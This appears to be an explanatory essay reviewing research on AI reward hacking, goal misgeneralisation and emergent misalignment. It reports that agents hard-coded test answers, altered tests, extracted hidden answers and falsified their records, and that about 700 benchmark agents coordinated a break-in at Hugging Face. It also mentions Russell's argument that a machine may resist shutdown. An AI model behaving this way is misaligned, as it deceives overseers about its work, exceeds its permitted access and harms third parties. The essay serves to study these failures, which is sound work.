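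### Rates of cheating

Thaman tested 13 models and found hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Roth and colleagues tested 12 mostly newer models and found average rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They counted a hack if it occurred at any point in three consecutive games, which gives a higher rate than counting games singly.

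Gabor and colleagues found much less cheating by three commercial coding agents. On 145 clearly stated problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to known tests directly into its program in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did so, but it altered a test file in 0.7% of cases. Claude Code also submitted solutions that worked for many inputs but not all on 20.7% of the problems. Gabor and colleagues consider these undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking, since they could be an honest best effort.

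The other nine problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, Codex hard-coded known answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Some had arbitrary expected outputs, so a program without hard-coded answers had almost no chance of passing. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the contrast with the clearly stated problems is large.

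A model that never cheats in one way may cheat often in another. In the text games, GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden answer but exploited the planted bug in 40% of trials. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but tampered with them in only 5.7%. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. A model's cheating rate therefore means little unless we know what opportunities it had to cheat.

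### Harder and longer tasks

Cheating increased with difficulty in several of these benchmarks, although the researchers made tasks difficult in different ways. Thaman wrote a harder version of each task, with more data, misleading extra files and tighter limits on time and memory. The opportunities for cheating stayed the same. The rate rose for all 13 models, including those that had never cheated on the standard version. These are some of the results:

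| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For the models that started near zero, each increase is too small to be statistically significant on its own. The evidence for an increase is that all the models changed in the same direction.

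Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each task uses the output of the one before. Rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four and rose sharply at five. The fifth task in every chain is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman thinks rates probably jumped there because the agent could no longer confirm that its work was right, so the length of the chain may not be the cause.

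In the text games, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the game and the planted hacks the same. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most of the five models they tested, though each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten trials. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Threatening the models with replacement if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less. When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, it almost always hacked again after its first hack.

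In SpecBench, larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. No gap exceeded 21 points on programs of fewer than 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 points on programs of more than 25,000 lines, meaning the agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Part of the growth is probably due to ordinary bugs rather than cheating, because larger programs have more combinations of features that can break.

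Giving agents more time to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

### Capability and training

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. They measured strength with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that is only a rough guide to programming ability. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences came from the hidden ones. A better programmer makes fewer honest mistakes when combining features, so the gap would shrink with capability even if stronger models were just as prone to cheating. The result shows that stronger models follow specifications better, but it is weaker evidence that they are more honest.

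Gabor and colleagues compared ten models from three developers and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time. Cheating did decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated unusually often on the clearly stated problems, to more recent ones. But the problems stayed the same while the models got better at solving them. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that the newer models still cheat on harder tasks. The results on difficulty make this a serious possibility.

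In the text games, cheating was not clearly related to ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without cheating (58.3%) and Gemma 4 the fewest (39.6%), yet their average hack rates were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.0%.

Training after pretraining seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. V3 cheated in 0.6% of Thaman's tests and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four kinds of task. OpenAI's models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, such as o1 (6.8%) and o3 (11.8%), also cheated more often than GPT-4o (0.9%).

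Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison strong evidence but not a clean experiment, because the two models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. The sample was also small. Each kind of task had ten instances of six steps, so one hack would be 1.7% of the steps, and it is unclear how V3's rate for one kind could be 0.4%. The sample is too small to establish small differences between models, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models is much larger.

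Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. According to Thaman, it was only one part of the Claude 4.5 models' training, which also included training for safety and helpfulness. These models cheated the least of the models tested and solved about as many tasks as o3.

### Training models on tests they can cheat

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how cheating develops during training. They trained open models by reinforcement learning on about 3,200 programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and below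 10% on the complete ones.

The hacking rate at the end of training rose sharply with model size, from 8% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold of scale, but the smallest model still hacked occasionally, and three sizes are not enough to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise.

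In the 14-billion-parameter model, the score on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. The score on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%, much like the overoptimisation curves for reward models. Before hacking became common, the model got better at three related tasks:

- By about step 27, it could often judge whether a given program really solved the problem.
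- By about step 47, it could often predict whether a limited set of tests would accept the program.
- By about step 103, it could often explain how a program might pass such tests without solving the problem.

Sustained hacking began only around step 164. At step 40, the model's stated reasoning described 82% of such programs as correct solutions, but at step 200 it described 74% as wrong. This suggests the hacking was not just a failure to understand the task.

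The researchers then replaced the incomplete tests with the complete ones partway through training. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they brought back the incomplete tests, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Accurate rewards had mostly stopped the hacking, but the model could still recognise and explain the loopholes.

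### How all of these findings can be true

Stronger models have smaller gaps in SpecBench, but larger models hacked more in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. These findings are compatible because more capable models are better both at doing the task and at exploiting flaws in how it is scored, as were the more capable simulated agents in the previous section.

A simple calculation shows how capability and difficulty can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with a fixed probability, that steps succeed or fail independently and that one failed step ruins the result. In Thaman's benchmark, successful honest solutions took a median of 12 steps on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Suppose also that cheating takes only two steps, as it did in the log search:

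| Chance that a step succeeds | Honest, 12 steps | Honest, 23 steps | Cheating, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 31% | 90% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% | 98% |

Cheating raises the less reliable agent's chance of success on the standard task by 36 points and the more reliable agent's by only 9, so a more capable agent has less to gain. Both gain more on the hard task, nearly 60 points for the weaker agent and 19 for the stronger one. The gain never reaches zero, because the shorter route is always a little more reliable. If developers give the stronger agent a 60-step task, its chance of honest success drops to 55%, about the same as the weaker agent's on 12 steps, so the improvement measured on a fixed benchmark can disappear on harder tasks without the benchmark showing it.

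An incentive to cheat has no effect unless the agent can find a way to do it. The smallest model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment may have cheated little because it rarely found loopholes or learned to exploit them. The agent must also be willing to cheat, which seems to depend largely on its training after pretraining. Agents cheat more if that training rewards successful cheating. If it penalises cheating or includes enough other lessons about acceptable conduct, they may do the work honestly even when cheating would be easier, as the Claude 4.5 models nearly always did.

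### What the benchmarks show about pretraining

All the agents in these studies were pretrained on broad data, so the studies don't show how often an agent without pretraining would have cheated. Some come closer than others to comparing agents with and without pretraining.

SpecBench and EvilGenie compare finished models that differ in size, pretraining data and later training, so they can't separate the effects of these differences. The experiments with harder games keep the model the same and change only the task, so they show that difficulty affects cheating regardless of pretraining.

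The models in the DeepSeek comparison share the same pretraining but cheat at very different rates, so broad pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a low rate. The comparison doesn't show whether different pretraining would also have changed the rate.

Beigi and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3, which different developers had pretrained on different data. Given the same exploitable tests, all three ended with hack rates between 45% and 50%. The choice among these web-scale datasets seems to have made little difference once the reward favoured cheating. This is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments on images, in which pretraining did not correct what the later objective wrongly rewarded.

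Improving the grader had a much clearer effect. Thaman moved the grader's files out of the agents' reach, checked intermediate steps and made the checks stricter. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models and tasks, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). These changes address premise 1 of the argument for brittleness, that the objective is only a proxy, by making the proxy more accurate. Thaman expects diminishing returns, since more capable agents may find subtler loopholes.

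### The quality of the experimental evidence

All of these benchmarks use test environments, and some contain deliberate temptations, so agents may behave differently in ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined this problem in 19 earlier studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

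Uuk and colleagues judged reward hacking "weakly plausible" on the basis of two studies. In one, reasoning models exploited loopholes in a task. In the other, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues consider it fairly clear that models can do such things, but uncertain whether they would without the special conditions of the experiments.

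"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies got the top rating for whether its results hold outside the experiment, and Uuk and colleagues found that stricter raters might call the evidence on reward hacking merely speculative. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover the benchmarks described above. Those benchmarks test many more models on more realistic tasks, but most can't show how agents behave in situations that weren't designed to measure cheating. Two cases from the summer of 2026 come closer to showing this.

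### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on its usual set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

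The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, but looked more than 20 times as capable when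 the cheating attempts were counted as successes.

The model cheated on METR tasks that are meant to measure ability, not to provoke cheating. OpenAI's documentation for the model, as quoted by R&D World, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate on its tasks may not apply elsewhere.

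METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would be more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, a drop in a benchmark's measured cheating rate could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit justification in that reasoning for 28% of their hacks, so monitoring the reasoning alone would have missed those hacks.

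OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

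OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

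Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The coding agents in EvilGenie whose tests rejected valid answers were in a similar situation, and they also cheated much more often than usual. The incident therefore fits the benchmark results on difficulty, although nobody had designed these tasks to tempt agents to cheat.

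The agents had soon worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they also wrongly believed that it would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat this imagined check, including by researching how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale.

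Several of the agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. They may have been pursuing a broader goal, such as beating the scorer for the whole group, or acting as team members do in human writing. METR's report describes this behaviour but doesn't establish its cause.

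The records were so extensive that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not have all the messages. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

### What an incident can show

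The attack shows that a competent system can do more harm when it fails than an incompetent one. The boat in CoastRunners exploited its score by driving in circles, which harmed nobody outside the game. An agent with as little skill would have failed its impossible security task and stopped there. These agents could write software, divide up work and break into a real company's systems, so the same kind of mismatch between score and intention had consequences for others. Much of this competence presumably came from pretraining, together with later training in programming and tool use.

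The incident doesn't provide a general failure rate. The 700 agents were 58% of the 1,200 that communicated and a small percentage of the tens of thousands launched, but neither figure would predict much about other uses. The agents influenced one another, so the 700 failures were not independent. Many had impossible tasks, and all were working on a benchmark about breaking into software. The investigators examined only agents that had joined the shared discussion, so they can't say how the rest handled similar tasks. Published investigations also rarely cover uneventful runs.

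Even a single case can show that a kind of failure is possible. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That reasonably describes how severe it was and how far the agents' cooperation went beyond what the benchmarks had tested. But it is a judgement about risk and doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

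The incident also doesn't show how much pretraining contributed to the agents' willingness to attack, as opposed to their ability. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of future incidents to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. Outsiders without access to training records can observe that a broadly pretrained system cheated, but they can't determine which stage of training taught it to.

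## Experiments on which goals a model carries into new situations

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of different training stages, because researchers choose what a model trains on and then test it in new situations. Many of these experiments look for goal misgeneralisation, where a model keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on program-generated levels whose layouts varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

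The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for getting the coin. But on every training level, an agent that just ran right earned as many points as one that sought the coin, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. Much of this success may be incidental, because a coin often lies in the agent's path, and a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. The agent kept moving to the right after passing the coin.

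To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the new environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, which means that pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than aimless behaviour does. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

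Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe both kinds of failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they paired it with a bot that took the wrong order, it followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them.

### How much variety was enough

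Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and a larger share helped more.

By a rough calculation, an agent that always runs right, never dies, and hits a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.55 ≈ 9.9 points per level, so it loses only about 1% of the available reward by ignoring the coin. Even this small loss was enough to change what the agents learned.

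However, the training had to vary the location of the goal. The 100,000 layouts had not helped, because the coin was at the end of every one. In a maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

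Web-scale pretraining may happen to include cases where the intended goal and a proxy for it call for different actions, and Shah and colleagues list it among the methods that often improve robustness. They see the main difficulty as anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment. Many conditions never change during training, and any of them could lead a model to learn the wrong goal, as the coin's fixed position did.

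An experiment with Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, shows that broad pretraining doesn't always lead a model to carry the intended goal into new situations. Gopher's prompt contained ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for unknown values and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour fitted a different goal, to ask at least one question before answering.

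Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Emergent misalignment

Gopher made its mistake within the task that its examples described. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

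Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the change spread, because nobody had picked those questions for their results. In the most important control, Betley and colleagues framed the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version caused much less misalignment, so the code alone could not explain the effect.

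Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and added several controls. They wrote requests for advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, the subtle ones slightly more so. Correct answers did not, so narrow fine-tuning alone was not the cause. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

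Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, to test whether fine-tuning had only worn away that training in the ordinary version. Beforehand, this model scored 7% on their measure because of a few narrow weaknesses, but it did not behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning.

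Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too caused broad misalignment, although a reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example. They infer that the bad behaviour was easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contained something corresponding to it.

### Characters learned in pretraining

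To predict web text well, a model has to take account of who is writing, because a doctor, a con artist and a film villain would continue the same sentence differently. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns many such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects among them. On this account, fine-tuning on code can change a model's answers about politics because a character's traits affect what it says on every subject.

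A made-up calculation shows how few training examples this might take. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant in a conversation is well-meaning rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to write each insecure program. Ten programs multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, a well-meaning assistant is just as likely to write it, so the programs don't change the odds. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation reproduces both the shift towards malice and its absence when the code is requested for a security course.

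Nadaf contrasts this with a second explanation that involves no character. The weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too, as a by-product of optimisation.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of the 2.1 million features, one they called a "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers.

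Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran identical answers through an open 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. The directions of these differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. When he added them to the model's activity without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

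He also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This increased misalignment by more than merging separately trained changes and the extra variety could explain, whereas it might have diluted the effect if breadth were a by-product. Bad advice on several subjects is also better evidence that the adviser is bad than the same amount of bad advice on one subject.

Other results fit less well. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have prevented more than a change of character. The security-course control failed in Nadaf's judged answers, where 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after training on the educational version and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary one. The first step of training pushed the model about 7% harder towards misaligned answers when the code lacked the educational framing, but a step on harmless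 chat pushed it harder still. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through post-training, so his results don't show whether the structure came from pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. They found similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for related text, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but misalignment appeared when the researchers turned the same content into requests and answers. A model can apparently learn about villains without behaving like one, and begins to behave like one when training puts the villain's words in the assistant's answers.

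There is therefore good evidence that broad misalignment depends on features shared across subjects, and suggestive evidence that pretraining created them. Shared features should also allow good behavior learned in one subject to spread to others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and fine-tuning on good data could reverse misalignment even when the data was unrelated to it.

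### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Many of the AI systems portrayed in web text behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model later behaves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

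The test questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations that the researchers took from articles, but not those from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
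|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad ones a small effect, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new situations. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI, possibly because a model with no examples has nothing to guide its choice when a harmful action looks useful.

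Giving all four models the same post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on stories of bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

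Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of what an agent would do. The researchers trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning. Good examples in pretraining did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

### When reward hacking spreads

Betley and colleagues deliberately put bad behaviour in the training data, but developers are more likely to reward it by accident, through flawed tests that AI agents can exploit. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) reported that reward hacking learned in real training environments spread to other misconduct. Tice and colleagues cite the paper as demonstrating that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training.

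*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in separate experiments. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack its reward, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made their model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. How much reward hacking changes a model's other behavior evidently depends on the model and the training.

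The remedy that worked in *Shallow Beliefs* was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way were about as well behaved as models that had never hacked. As with the security course, hacking is no longer a sign of bad character if the user asked for it. The method leaves the faulty reward in place and only limits what else the model learns from it.

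*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to give a model the same idea through artificial documents before training. The model then maintained that hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent the misalignment. Under a simple version of the character explanation, it should have, because a model with this belief has no reason to take hacking as a sign of malice. The model's stated view of hacking seems to have had little influence on what it learned from doing it.

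Anthropic also reports, in a post on its Alignment Science Blog, that developers may find it hard to pick an effective inoculation prompt in advance and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

### Systematic and erratic failures

An agent that runs past every coin fails in the same way each time. Other failures change from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the proportions by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

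error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Incoherence here means the share of error due to variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. Averaging four attempts would cut the second model's error to 1 and leave the first model's at 4.

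The tests covered multiple-choice exams, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their failures became. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

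However, their measure can score a change of character as mostly erratic. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a 20% chance of answering any given question maliciously, and malicious answers are scored as 1 and good ones as 0. Its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%. All its bad answers might still express the same character, so low consistency doesn't rule out a common cause.

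Hägele and colleagues also believe that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws. They split bias into two kinds. The first is how far the model departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the designers want. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink, and they worry that the second would then dominate wherever the objective is badly specified. For example, a better-trained boat in CoastRunners would circle the lagoon more reliably. Their results are somewhat reassuring about goals that models pick up by accident, but not about objectives that reward the wrong thing.

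### How well developers can repair these failures

The model recovered quickly after training on 200 harmless examples, but such repairs may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). According to a summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), mixing in other data, later fine-tuning on harmless examples and inoculation prompting all hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training context.

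Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for repairs. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and reward hacking. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a small open model and scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

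(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from optimising on a single benchmark did not generalise. As with the coins, the model needed training pressure from cases that differed in the right ways.

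The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In an early test on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

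These repairs depend on someone having noticed a failure and built a test for it, so the agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is rare or unknown. A benchmark is also itself a proxy for good behaviour in actual use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

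## The dispute over what this evidence does to the brittleness argument

The argument that fixed objectives are dangerous is older than large-scale pretraining, and its best-known versions concern machines far more capable than an image classifier. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human morals in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagined a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, which would find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers take part in much of this dispute.

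Yudkowsky claimed that losing any one of several values would do this much harm, but he did not claim this of every value. He also did not claim that a machine would fail to understand people. A mind without boredom could know exactly what boredom is and still not object to repetition.

Whether value is fragile in this sense depends on how its parts combine and how hard a system optimises. Suppose a system divides its resources between pleasure (a share a) and novelty (a share b), people would prefer an even split, and the objective counts only pleasure. If people need both, let the true value be 4ab. If each is worth having on its own, let it be (√a + √b)/√2. Both formulas give 100% for an even split:

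| Share spent on pleasure | Value if people need both | Value if each counts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 36% | 89% |
| 100% | 0% | 71% |

Mild optimisation does little harm in either case. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both a missing value that people can't do without and a system that optimises very hard.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a broader case against the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise as well as it can. People can't write down everything they care about, so a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. It may also resist being switched off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell did not argue that all such systems fail, and his argument doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anyone.

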